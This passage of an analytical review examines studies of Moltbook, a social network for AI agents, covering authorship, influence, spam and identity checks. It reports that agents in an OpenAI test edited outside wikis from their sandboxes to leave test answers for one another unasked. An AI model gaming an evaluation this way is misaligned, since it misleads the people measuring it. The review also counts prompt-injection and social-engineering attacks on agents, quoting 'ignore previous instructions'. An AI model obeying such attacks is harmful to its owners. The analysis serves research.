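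The file may also account for some of what Li attributes to owners. In it, Moltbook invited every agent to discuss life as an agent, which leads fairly naturally to consciousness, one of the three themes that Li traced to an irregular agent. Agents that read the file had already received this invitation, whoever wrote the first post about consciousness.

### Can anyone tell who was responsible?

Li wanted to answer an earlier, more pessimistic view from the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American group that studies online manipulation. It had examined about 47,000 posts from the first three days. According to Li, the institute called the question of whether humans or AI had written the posts "fundamentally ambiguous", because people could influence the agents in several ways that the site's design could not prevent.

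*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders can't tell from what they observe whether an agent wrote a post by itself. For any post that it did, the agent's owner could have produced the same one with a private instruction to write on that topic, in that forum's style, at about that time. Outsiders can see the text, the time, the votes and the replies, but they can't see the instruction, so a better detection program wouldn't help.

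This argument means that no one can be certain whether an agent or its owner decided what a single post said, though one may be more likely than the other. An owner might well write the announcement of a new cryptocurrency, but owners are much less likely to have dictated several hundred thousand short comments, most of which nobody answered.

According to *Behind the Prompt*, an agent's response to an unexpected event is more likely to be autonomous if it comes faster than a person could write and send an instruction. A slow response doesn't show whether a person was involved. Among the comments in Eziz's data that received a direct reply, half got one within 4.55 seconds, which is too fast for an owner to have read the comment and typed an answer. But a simple script could reply that fast, and so could an agent whose owner had told it to answer everyone.

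Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues also argue that researchers can compare groups of agents even when they can't judge individual posts. They ranked agents by signals such as karma, a verified email address and a link to an owner. The top 40% spaced their posts more unevenly than the bottom 40%, which the researchers describe as posting "more spontaneously". Under Li's interpretation, the same unevenness would suggest that people were directing the higher-ranked agents. Researchers therefore can't tell from this difference alone which group is more autonomous.

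Owners can also influence agents without giving them orders. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* compares 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X, using 43 measures of topics, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the agents' profiles had no public description. Agents that resembled their owners in one respect also tended to do so in others. The likely reason is that an OpenClaw agent regularly reads its owner's messages and files, and picks up the owner's interests and habits from them.

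The researchers could not see the agents' private SOUL.md files, so an agent with an empty profile might still have had detailed instructions. They also state that the owners' posts came before the agents joined Moltbook, but they collected each owner's latest posts up to 7 February, which could include some about the agent itself. The resemblance remains, but part of it may come from deliberate instructions or from owners writing about their agents.

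Influence of this kind makes some cases very hard to classify. Astral Codex Ten describes an agent, Eudaemon, that promoted its own user's app, and suggests the cause was excessive loyalty, "maybe with a side of direct human puppeteering". The user may have ordered the promotion, or the agent may equally have known about the app from its daily work and decided that praising it would be helpful. The posts and their timing could be identical in both cases.

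*When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of malicious content on Moltbook, similarly treats autonomy as a matter of degree, because agents follow files that people wrote and those files leave them varying amounts of freedom. Researchers could place agents on such a scale if owners shared those files and a log of whether the timer or a message from the owner had started each session. The log would have shown whether an owner gave an order or only closed a laptop, which Li had to guess from the gaps.

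## Do the agents influence one another and work together?

Owners' logs would show who started each session, but not whether one agent's posts changed what another agent did, so researchers have looked for evidence of that influence in the public record. On Moltbook, they have found good evidence that agents react to the post they are reading, weak evidence that the reaction lasts, and almost none that agents divide up a task and finish it together. The best evidence of joint work comes from a different site, a small public wiki where AI agents that OpenAI was testing started leaving answers for one another in May and June 2026.

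### Many comments, few conversations

Some of Moltbook's resemblance to human sites did not last. De Marzo and colleagues found that in the launch weeks the number of comments per post followed a clean power law, which many researchers treat as a hallmark of a self-organising system. Over eight months, the comment counts did not follow that pattern, because very large discussions were rarer than a power law predicts.

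The agents' conversations looked less human from the start. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents commented in only 8.6% of the threads they started, compared with 30–40% for original posters on Reddit. In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply.

That last figure understates how much discussions on the site branch. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments had no replies to comments. The median thread in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had just two commenters, which left little room for branching, and their main crawl missed some nested replies.

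Another common measure is reciprocity, the share of links that go both ways. If one agent comments on another's post and the second never comments back, the link is one-way. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,151,825 links, of which 37,710 (3.3%) were reciprocated, two for each of 18,855 pairs of agents. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result, as did *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 148,335 agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports a much higher figure, perhaps because it covers the first few days, when the site was small and agents were more likely to meet twice.

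| Data | Period | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* | First 3.5 days | 19.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | First 9 days | 4.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 3.3% |
| Twitter, who follows whom | 2010 | 22% |
| Other human online communities | Various | 30–60% |

The comparison with Twitter is loose, because commenting back takes more thought than clicking to follow back. A few very active accounts also lower Moltbook's reciprocity. In the data behind *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, which end on 8 February, nine accounts wrote 40% of all comments. If a site has 10,000 links and 3,000 of them go both ways, its reciprocity is 30%. If one spam account then comments on posts by 10,000 agents and none of them comments back, reciprocity falls to 15%, even though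 the other agents are behaving as before.

Agents stay away from the threads they start, which spam doesn't explain. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the heartbeat file, which instructed agents to check the feed, perhaps comment, perhaps post, and move on. This is plausible, and would mean the lack of conversation reflects Moltbook's instructions as much as the agents' abilities.

The pattern continued into the summer. In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) compared Moltbook up to 31 July with six months of Reddit in 2008, when Reddit had just let users open their own forums. They sorted connected groups of three users by who had commented on whom. Groups in which one member commented on the other two and got nothing back from either were much more common on Moltbook. Groups with replies in both directions were more common on Reddit.

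*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions, and that well-connected agents tended to interact with poorly connected ones. The network differed from randomised versions of itself, so the pattern isn't simply a result of some agents being more active than others, but the feed's ranking could still explain it.

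It is harder to tell whether comments respond to what the post says. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a program trained on human debates and social media to classify how comments relate to posts. It found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases and disagreement in 0.01%. The disagreement figure is hard to believe, because Feng and colleagues used a language model to look for open hostility between agents and found it in 3.6% of comments even under peaceful posts. Open hostility should be rarer than disagreement, so the debate program probably missed most disagreements, and it may have missed other connections too.

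### Do upvotes and replies change what agents write?

An agent that resembles the agents it talks to may have picked up their habits, or it may have sought out similar agents. *Let There Be Claws* cites a well-known result from research on human networks that observational data generally can't separate these explanations. Any claim of influence therefore depends on what the researchers compared the agents with.

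Feng and colleagues conclude that agents respond strongly to social rewards and converge on local norms. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, which covers the same site over nearly the same weeks, describes it as "interaction without influence".

Feng and colleagues offer weak evidence that rewards make agents post more. For each agent, they calculated the share of posts that came after its most upvoted one, and they took a share above half as a sign that success had made the agent more active. The share averaged about 60% among agents with the most karma and about 35% among those with karma of around 5.

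Chance alone would produce much of this pattern. If an agent has three posts and each is equally likely to be the most popular, the share of its posts that come after the most popular one is two-thirds, one-third or zero, which averages one-third. For *n* posts the average is (*n* − 1)/(2*n*), which approaches one-half as *n* grows. So agents with few posts should average near a third and prolific agents near a half, whether or not they notice upvotes. Only the excess above half needs another explanation. Moltbook's audience was largest in early February, so many agents that stayed on may have had their most popular post early.

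Feng and colleagues also report that success changes what agents write about. They used a program that represents the meaning of text as numbers to measure how similar agents' posts were to their descriptions of themselves. Among 9,214 agents, average similarity fell from 0.345 before each agent's most upvoted post to 0.256 after it.

But Feng and colleagues did not compare these agents with similar ones that had no success. Posts were drifting away from the self-descriptions anyway. For agents active at least a week, the running average fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. On 9 February, accounts also published 356,389 near-identical posts in a fixed format that created tokens called "mbc-20", and these made up 96% of that day's posts. An agent that had its best post in the first week and then published token posts would appear to have abandoned its personality after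 success. Feng and colleagues do not report excluding the token posts from this comparison.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* uses the same text-comparison program with better controls. In one test, the researchers divided an agent's posts into runs of ten and picked the top and bottom 30% by score. They checked whether the next ten posts were closer to the top posts and further from the bottom ones. The results were almost the same when they shuffled the scores, so agents did not seem to be learning from votes.

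Another test compared 20 of an agent's posts from before it commented on a post with 20 from after, to see whether its writing had become more similar to that post. It had not, or no more than to a random post from the same day.

These tests could still have missed some influence. Less than two weeks of data contain few agents with 20 posts both before and after a comment, and many of those agents may be scripts. More than half of Moltbook's posts receive no upvotes, so an agent's "successes" and "failures" may hardly differ. An average of zero could also hide a minority of agents that adapt.

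The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 (33%) received comments, compared with 81% of posts in the same dataset, and only one received recommendations that pointed to something real. This suggests that agents had no shared idea of who mattered on the site, although they may have ignored the questions because they came from an unknown account.

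The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because an agent can post more after a success, or drift from its self-description, without its posts becoming more like those that did well. The studies also cover different periods, and the data with the shuffled scores end the day before the token flood. Both address whether votes shape later content, and on that question the shuffled test deserves more weight. Lasting influence on Moltbook has been neither proven nor ruled out.

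There is better evidence for short-lived reactions. Feng and colleagues found hostility in 13.7% of comments under hostile posts, compared with 3.6% under other posts. The tone of a post probably has some effect on the agents replying to it, though some subjects may attract hostility by themselves. But most hostile comments got no reply, and agents that did reply were usually neutral.

Agents also complained about the tokens. Feng and colleagues found 886 different posts discussing the token system in forums that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency, and 305 of them objected to it. Some came from forums that the token posts had never reached. Feng and colleagues call this norm enforcement, but they did not check whether anyone stopped posting tokens because of the complaints. Their evidence therefore shows that agents react to one another's behaviour, but not that they enforce norms.

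Feng and colleagues' evidence for the norms has a similar gap. They grouped the posts in each of 189 forums by meaning and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear pattern. In 130 forums, at least one group did. But a script that posts the same template all day would pass this test, and the token template did pass it. They checked the model's judgement against the token posts. This check shows that the model can recognise a template, but not that agents learned the other patterns from one another.

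Local norms should also keep a forum on topic, but Di Ciocco and colleagues found that the match between a Moltbook forum's name and its posts weakened over six months. On early Reddit, it stayed about the same. They also found that Moltbook forums that shared many users were only slightly more alike than forums grouped at random (average similarity of 0.426 versus 0.347). The difference was larger on Reddit (0.609 versus 0.344).

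Moltbook's own instructions had a clearer effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files to date six changes, then looked at what agents did after them. A redesign of the heartbeat file on about 1 March halved the number of daily posts. Agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist they carried out on each visit. An outsider could mistake such a shift for a trend spreading between agents.

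An experiment that assigned votes at random could separate these explanations. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which researchers gave a single upvote to randomly chosen comments on a website used by people, and found that the next reader was 32% more likely to upvote them. None of the Moltbook studies described here assigned votes at random.

### Do phrases spread from one agent to another?

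Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, tried to measure influence through language. They studied 90,704 agents between 28 January and 20 February and looked for "cascades", in which a phrase appears in one agent's post and later in others'. They then estimated how the chance of using a phrase depends on *x*, the number of times an agent has been exposed to it:

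log-odds of adoption = −4.88 + 0.328*x* − 0.0074*x*²

The log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of adoption. After one exposure they are −4.56, a probability of about 1%. The probability rises to about 9% after ten exposures, peaks at 22% near the twenty-second, and falls below 1% by the forty-fourth. The fall may only reflect the choice of equation, because a curve with a negative squared term eventually turns down.

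Yee and Koh conclude from the negative squared term that extra exposures bring diminishing returns, and they say the curve rules out an accelerating pattern. Each exposure does add less to the log-odds than the one before. But each adds more to the probability than the one before until about the thirteenth, so the curve looks more like the accelerating pattern for the first dozen exposures.

In a second model, Yee and Koh estimated how quickly agents adopt a phrase and got the opposite result. The hazard ratio was 0.528, which means that each additional exposure goes with a 47% lower rate of adoption at any given moment. If this held for every exposure, ten exposures would cut the rate by a factor of almost 600, whereas in the first model they raise the probability of adoption almost twelvefold.

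Both results could describe the data correctly without showing what exposure does. The hazard model covers only agents that have not yet used the phrase. An agent that has seen "my human" twenty times without using it may be a script that posts weather reports and never will use it, and the rate falls as such agents make up more of those that remain. The other curve may rise because busy agents both see more posts and write more, which gives them more chances to use any phrase. Yee and Koh suggest that familiarity puts agents off, but the data do not single out that explanation.

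The definition of a cascade is a bigger problem. Yee and Koh count any phrase of two to five words as a cascade if at least two agents use it. They say the two-word minimum avoids accidental matches on common pairs of words, but it still allows pairs such as "of the". They also consider longer matches unlikely to arise independently, which is reasonable for people but much less so for agents that run on the same model and read the same instruction file.

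Yee and Koh report 8.6 million adoptions from about 2.7 million interactions, or roughly three per interaction, which suggests that their method counts ordinary language as adoption. Templates must account for many of the other adoptions. According to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, 34.1% of messages in the first days were exact copies of a template, and token posts make up 57.2% of all posts in Feng and colleagues' data. The period Yee and Koh studied includes the day of the flood.

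Cascade sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 2.57, which Yee and Koh take as a baseline for how far information spreads. But word frequencies have a similar shape in almost any large collection of text, because a few words are very common and most are rare. A better test of whether agents influence one another would track words invented on the site, since an agent is unlikely to use one it hasn't seen.

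### Eleven successful threads

Yee and Koh also looked for agents working together. They searched 60,045 technical threads for ones that had at least three agents, at least five comments and a technical keyword, and that lasted at least 30 minutes. Only 164 threads (0.27%) qualified.

They scored each thread from 0 to 1. A thread could earn up to 0.3 for containing code, 0.3 for the quality of its comments (judged by tone and length), 0.2 for including tests, and 0.2 for code that a computer could parse. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as success, and eleven of the 164 threads (6.7%) reached it.

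Threads with several agents also scored 0.88 standard deviations lower than comparable threads with a single agent, which is a large difference. Yee and Koh attribute it to the extra work of coordinating, but acknowledge that threads that keep several agents busy for half an hour may deal with harder problems and so might have scored badly however many agents took part.

The scoring also favours threads that contain code. A thread without code can earn at most 0.3, so it fails even if the agents find the cause of a bug and explain it perfectly. In a single-agent thread of the same length, one agent comments repeatedly on its own post, perhaps to publish a program in instalments. A thread like that would score well even if the agent hadn't solved a problem.

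The study therefore doesn't show that working together makes agents worse. It also doesn't show that 164 groups worked together, because three agents can each offer unrelated advice under the same post for half an hour. Yee and Koh would have to find one agent building on or testing another's code to identify a division of labour. The roles they assign, such as "initiator" and "amplifier", reflect how much an agent posts or comments, not what it contributes to a shared task. Even by this measure, 91% of agents had no special role.

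The token flood was a much larger collective event. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes the first wave of token posts as spontaneous and a sign that coordination can arise quickly when there is something to gain. But an agent could create a token without help from any other agent, so the agents may have picked up the idea from one another without working together. A few operators with scripts could also have published most of the posts.

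### After the first two months

The results on rewards, phrases and technical threads all come from January and February 2026, when Moltbook was at its busiest and strangest, and they reflect the models owners could use then. Yee and Koh mention Claude, GPT-4 and open-source models, but their data do not record which model ran which agent. A dataset's dates therefore show only the newest models it could include.

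Cha and Kim (2026) studied a later period in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*. An earlier version of the paper, *The Synthetic Social Graph*, covered 14 to 28 April, and the revised one covers 19 April to 3 May. By then, posting had become much more concentrated. Only 3,479 accounts posted during those fifteen days, and a tenth of them wrote 78% of the 202,213 posts. One account posted 6,384 times, about once every three and a half minutes.

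Cha and Kim studied when agents start to write as a group, making claims about what "we agents" are owed or threatened by. Such claims appeared in 11.9% of posts about court rulings and regulation, compared with 3.0% of posts that weren't about outside events. Only 26 of the 227 accounts in the sample made any of these claims, and two of them made 44% of the total. One account wrote nearly half of the claims about law and regulation, so the higher rate may reflect a few accounts rather than a community responding to news that affects it.

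The counts are uncertain because a second language model confirmed only 19 of 50 claims that the first had identified. Still, the concentration means that a handful of busy accounts could be responsible for much of the activity reported in earlier studies, such as Feng and colleagues' study of forums and threads. Cha and Kim planned to track whether distinctive phrases from these posts spread to other forums, a useful test of influence, but had not yet done so.

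Di Ciocco and colleagues' data run to July and De Marzo and colleagues' to October, so both datasets could include models from the spring and summer. Neither study tests whether agents work together. Newer agents may collaborate on Moltbook in ways that the February studies would have missed.

### Agents that left each other the answers

The agents on the wiki stood to gain from one another. In the test described in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026), OpenAI placed each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and asked it for a number from a public statistics website. After a wait, typically ten to ninety minutes, the agent got a variation of the same question, and this happened five or six times in all.

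The agents discovered that they could edit several small German wikis from inside the sandbox. An agent on the fourth question would write down the questions it had been asked and its answers, so that another agent still on the second could prepare. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. Agents typically stayed active for only an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, so one group could pass information to the next only through the wikis. Four independent researchers published the full record in September 2026.

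This comes much closer to joint action than anything on Moltbook. Agents at different stages made different contributions, and together produced a set of advance answers that none could have produced alone. But this division of labour came from the test's timetable rather than a plan. The agents never built an index of the wiki, and 88% of its pages had no links from other pages. De Marzo and colleagues studied how the agents wrote to one another, but not whether the notes improved their scores.

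OpenAI ran all the agents on the wiki and may well have used the same model for all of them. On Moltbook, those would be good reasons to doubt that agents had influenced one another. But the wiki's record also includes what each agent could see before it wrote, so De Marzo and colleagues could check whether agents followed it.

Agents closely followed one another's choice of username. The wiki asked for a username, and agents made up names such as OpenAIResearchHelperMay08. If a fifth of the latest thirty names contained "Scout", about a fifth of new agents used it too. "Watcher" was common on 17 June and "Scout" on 20 June. A shared model could explain why agents prefer the same name, but not why that preference changed within three days.

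The agents chose words in the same way. Some wrote "R4" for the fourth round of the test and others "#4". De Marzo and colleagues describe the probability that an agent writes the first form as

*P* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*s*

Here *s* is the share of that form among the examples already on the page, *a* is the chance that an agent writes it when the page has only the other form, and *b* is the chance that an agent writes the other form when the page has only this one. If *a* is 5% and *b* is 4%, an agent writes "R4" 5% of the time when it sees only "#4", about half the time when it sees an even mixture, and 96% of the time when it sees only "R4".

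For terms invented on the wiki, *a* and *b* added up to 9% on average, so agents mostly copied. For habits such as capital letters and number formats, they added up to 28%, because agents more often wrote as they would have anyway. Yee and Koh's phrases lacked this comparison, which distinguishes between words that agents must have picked up and words that the model tends to produce by itself.

Different pages also settled on different forms. When a page and the latest edits elsewhere on the wiki favoured opposite forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time. Agents on the same page were often working on the same task, which could explain some of the similarity in their wording but is less likely to explain whether they wrote "R4" or "#4".

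The record shows only what was available to each agent, not what it read. Copying also doesn't require much judgement. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced the main patterns with simple models in which agents copy whatever is in view without judging its quality. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) similarly found that language-model agents in a laboratory search game copied more than people did, and that copying was only weakly linked to reward.

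A group like this can organise itself without a leader, but it is also easy to steer. Whoever writes on a page first has a good chance of setting the terms that later agents use, even without access to the agents or their instructions.

Agents could read one another's text on both the wiki and Moltbook, but they cooperated on the wiki and did so very little on Moltbook. The most likely reason is that the wiki agents had the same task at about the same time, and each could do better by reading what the others had written. An agent on Moltbook usually has its own owner and its own work, and loses nothing by ignoring a thread. But the wiki agents also came later and may have run on more capable models, and nobody has yet tested whether Moltbook's agents would cooperate if they had a shared task.

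## What happened to spam when identity checks failed, and when they were tightened?

Moltbook's agents seldom shared a task, but many of their operators wanted the same things, such as attention for a product or cryptocurrency tokens to sell. Identity checks and rate limits should restrict how much spam one person can post. Moltbook's checks failed completely at the end of January 2026, and the site tightened them in several steps over the following month. Spam rose after most of those steps. The checks probably didn't cause the increase, because much else changed at the same time, but it is hard to find a step that clearly reduced spam.

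### An open database

On 31 January, Wiz reported to Moltbook that anyone could read and change its database. The site's page code contained a key to the database, which is normal with Supabase, the hosting service Moltbook used. The key is harmless if the site also limits which records each visitor may see, but Moltbook had no such limits. Schlicht has said that AI wrote all of the site's code.

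The database contained the API keys of about 1.5 million agents, along with the secret tokens and codes that people use to claim them. With these, a stranger could have posted as any agent, and perhaps become the recorded owner of an unclaimed one.

Wiz counted about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents, and concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But probably very few owners had close to 88 agents. Moltbook did not limit how many accounts a script could register, and an account could exist without an owner. Zerhoudi and colleagues later found that almost every X account linked to Moltbook had just one agent. If this was already true in January, about 17,000 agents had owners, and a few scripts could have registered the other 1.48 million. Only 22,020 agents in Li's data had posted or commented by 5 February.

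For research, outsiders' ability to change the database matters more than the size of the fleets. Wiz tested this ability by replacing the title and text of a live post. Moltbook's first two repairs protected private records, but outsiders could still edit public posts until 00:44 UTC on 1 February. Wiz considers posts, votes and karma from before then doubtful. The last repair came at 01:00, about three hours after Wiz's first message.

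This affects much of the evidence about the first week. Li traced the viral themes to the accounts that first posted about them, but someone else could have used those accounts or altered their posts. There is no sign that this happened on a large scale. Wiz showed that edits were possible but did not show that anyone else had made them, and few people would have gained anything by rewriting an ordinary post.

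Scores are much less trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues list four posts with between 585,886 and 730,718 points each, although their data contain only 27,269 agents. They also describe a post, "The Scoreboard is Fake", that included working code for cheating the voting system. The code sent fifty votes at once, presumably so that the server would count several before it detected that the account had already voted.

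In the data that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected up to 9 March, no post has more than 7,858 upvotes, and all 1.3 million posts together have about 3.2 million upvotes. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the four posts alone had nearly 2.8 million points, so Moltbook probably corrected or removed their scores. Researchers who used the early scores could have mistaken an agent that cheated for one that many others admired.

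### After every operator had to log in again

The shutdown and key reset that followed stopped anyone who had copied an old key from using it, but also forced honest operators to reconnect their agents by hand. The reset was therefore an unplanned test of what happens when a site makes all its members repeat a step to regain access.

Li compared posts from 27–31 January with posts from 3–5 February. A language model had rated each post for marketing and cryptocurrency promotion. The share of strongly promotional posts rose from 20.1% to 28.0%, while the share hostile to humans fell from 0.43% to 0.14%.

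Li's explanation is that people with something to sell were the most motivated to return. A reset keeps out people who don't care enough to come back, and someone promoting a token may care more than someone whose agent jokes about overthrowing humanity. The reset didn't test how an agent would behave afterwards.

The share of promotional posts could have risen without promoters posting more. Before the shutdown, about 201 of every 1,000 posts were promotional. If promoters kept posting at the same rate and the other 799 posts fell by 35%, to 517, the promotional share would be 28%. Li also found that the share of casual social posts fell by 59.8% and the share of technical posts rose by 33.4%, which is consistent with casual users staying away.

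But promotion was already increasing before the reset, from 13% of posts on 27 and 28 January to 21% on 31 January. The seven-point rise across the shutdown could be the same trend continuing as more people learned that the site had an audience.

New arrivals are another possible cause. Moltbook was in the news, and agents that joined after it reopened had no old key to replace. If many of them were promotional, the promotional share would have risen even if every earlier agent had returned. Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether, among accounts that had posted before the shutdown, the promotional ones were more likely to return than the others.

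The fall in hostile posts is even harder to attribute to the reset. In the second version of the study, which runs to 10 February, only 0.06% of posts after the shutdown are hostile. Their share must therefore have kept falling after 5 February, by which time operators had had days to reconnect. Fading interest or the token posts of 9 February would explain this better than the reset.

The idea that hurdles favour the motivated also fits almost any result. If hostile posts had become more common, one could say that hostile operators were the most determined. Testing the idea would require a measure of motivation that doesn't depend on who returned, such as how much time or money operators had put into their agents beforehand.

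### The flood of 5 February

Soon after the site reopened, four accounts named EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone flooded it with comments. Li collected 131,399 comments from them, 32% of the 405,707 in the first version of the study. Of their comments with a usable timestamp, 99.8% came on 5 February. The four had also posted 120 comments on 31 January, so at least some of them existed before the shutdown and had re-authenticated with new keys.

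EnronEnjoyer alone wrote 46,074 comments. If nearly all of them came on 5 February, as the timestamps suggest, the account averaged about 32 a minute for the whole day. On 31 January, Moltbook had set a limit of 100 comments a day. EnronEnjoyer's total was about 460 times that, so Moltbook can't have been enforcing the limit.

Other accounts exceeded the limit too. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that comments peaked at 2.2 million in a single day between 4 and 6 February. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026), a study of the site's first twelve days, counted 16,419 agents that commented. If all of them had used their full allowance on the same day, they would have produced only about 1.6 million comments.

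The four accounts' share of all comments is less certain than their number. In the second version of the study, Li estimated that the site had 3.86 million comments by 10 February, far more than either version covers. Brach and colleagues collected 2.2 million from the first twelve days. If Li found every comment the four accounts wrote, those comments would make up only 6% of the 3.86 million.

Li probably missed some of their comments, however. Li found 14,136 by SlimeZone, while Zhang and colleagues found 19,975 in a different collection, where the four accounts wrote 28% of the comments. The accounts' true share was probably between 6% and about 30%.

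### One operator or four?

Li concludes that one person ran the four accounts. On 877 posts where at least two of the accounts commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute.

Short gaps alone are weak evidence, because separate scripts that watch for new posts will also arrive at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues found that half of all first comments came within 16 seconds of the post. But the four accounts took about twelve minutes on average to reach a new post, and separately run accounts would be unlikely to wait that long and then repeatedly arrive within seconds of each other.

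The text of the comments gives some reason to doubt that there was one operator. In the second version, Li measured how similar each account's comments were to one another. The average was 0.157 for accounts in the group, compared with 0.258 for ordinary accounts. Comments by different members of the group were about as dissimilar (0.160). Li takes this as a sign of either several operators or deliberately varied instructions. One operator could produce varied text, since a language model can vary its wording on request.

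The high-scoring posts are stronger evidence of a common source. Three of the four accounts wrote posts that appear on Zhang and colleagues' list of impossible scores: "Awakening to Autonomy", "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains" and one with a Chinese title meaning "Path to Autonomy". The accounts shared a theme and a way of getting votes, and they commented frantically on the same day. Most likely, one operator or a small team ran them.

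Tighter rules probably didn't end the flood, and the operator may simply have stopped. Li writes that the four accounts' share of comments fell to 0.5% "after platform intervention", but doesn't identify an intervention. Moltbook's limits on new agents came three days later and did not apply to accounts more than a day old. Li had also switched to collecting comments mainly from busy posts, so the earlier and later shares are hard to compare.

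### Tokens, traded votes and attacks

The token posts had a different cause. To create a token called CLAW, an agent had to publish a short line of code naming the token and the action. Zhang and colleagues found the same line posted 2,411 times under 136 names and called it the site's largest coordinated operation. But the format was fixed, so 136 strangers who each wanted tokens would have published the same line without coordinating.

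Account names are better evidence of a single operator. Zhang and colleagues found 141 numbered variants of the name "coalition_node", which independent owners are unlikely to have chosen. They also found two accounts that were active together in 61 of 64 ten-minute periods.

Altogether, 3,734 agents (13.7%) showed at least one of the signs of coordination. One of those signs was replying to one's own posts, which requires only one account, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many agents shared an operator.

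The 356,389 token posts of 9 February came a day after Moltbook limited new agents to three posts in their first 24 hours. At three posts each, it would have taken almost 119,000 new accounts to publish them, nearly as many as the 120,811 accounts that posted at all during the forty days Zerhoudi and colleagues studied. Either older accounts wrote most of the token posts or the limit wasn't working. The idea of creating tokens may have spread between agents, but owners could also have heard about it elsewhere and told their agents to join in.

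Some accounts tried to trade votes. Li found 118 posts with the identical text "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans". These posts show only that someone offered a trade. A completed trade would be coordination, because each side's vote would depend on the other's. The identical wording suggests one operator or a copied template. A few posts proposed private languages for agents, an idea common enough in science fiction that several agents or owners could have thought of it independently.

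Zhang and colleagues also used a program that looks for patterns in text to search for attacks on other agents. It flagged 15,915 cases, about 3% of posts and comments.

| Type | Share of flagged cases | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| API injection | 61.5% | Commands for an agent to send to a server |
| Social engineering | 31.9% | Persuading an agent, for example to abandon its safety rules |
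| Prompt injection | 3.7% | Text that an agent may follow as an instruction, such as "ignore previous instructions" |

Zhang and colleagues found that social engineering was more common than prompt injection. They write that it "far outperforms" prompt injection, but their percentages don't measure how often either one worked. Of the responses to attacks, 4.9% showed signs of compliance, 7.5% contained warnings or reports, and another 17.0% discussed the attack as philosophy. An agent that writes a compliant reply may not have done what the attacker wanted.

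The division between the types is also partly arbitrary. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026), a record of the site's first 78 days, counts commands to a server as prompt injection. By that definition, most of the attacks in the table would be prompt injection. The paper flags 9,247 posts by 1,746 agents, or 0.35% of all posts. Some of these may be harmless, because Moltbook's own instructions consist largely of such commands, and an agent explaining how to post would quote them.

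Zhang and colleagues' claim that the site rewarded attacks depends heavily on the manipulated scores. Attack posts averaged 309.3 points, compared with 51.3 for other posts. Even if all 15,915 flagged cases were posts, their scores would total about 4.9 million points. The four posts with impossible scores, which Zhang and colleagues class as social engineering, would account for more than half of that.

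One operator or a small group was probably behind those four posts, since three came from the flood accounts. Many other attacks may have come from people with similar aims. To show that an attack spread between agents, researchers would have to find agents that repeated it after reading it, which they can't do by counting suspicious text.

### When Moltbook changed the rules

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the site before and after the six changes they had dated, usually over seven days on each side.

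| Date | Change | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit on comments | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Heartbeat every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with any comments: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | Actions per new agent on its first day: 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | Cryptocurrency posts there: 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
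| 25 February | Puzzle added to the instructions; looser rules on following | Posts flagged as spam: 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New heartbeat instructions | Posts a day: down 48% |

The limits on new agents can't explain most of the fall, although they seem to have had a dramatic effect. New agents published almost as many posts as before, but their other actions, mainly comments, dropped from about 29 to 0.4 on the first day. A limit of 20 comments is no reason for agents to stop commenting almost entirely.

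A better explanation is that a different kind of agent was joining. The number of new agents rose from 24,478 in the week before the change to 68,629 in the week after, when the token craze peaked. An agent created to collect tokens has to post but doesn't need to comment.

The ban on cryptocurrency promotion has a similar problem. Cryptocurrency posts in m/general, the largest forum, fell by 83%, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. On these figures, other posts in the forum fell by about 79%, so most of the drop came from a general decline in posting, and the ban can have added only a little.

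Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the February puzzle did not reduce spam. The share of posts flagged as spam almost doubled, and the total number of posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, so flagged posts increased nearly fivefold.

But two-thirds of the posts counted were still hidden from readers, awaiting a solution to the puzzle. The number of verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day. All of the flagged posts could have been among the hidden ones, in which case the puzzle would have protected readers quite well. The share of spam among verified posts would show whether it did.

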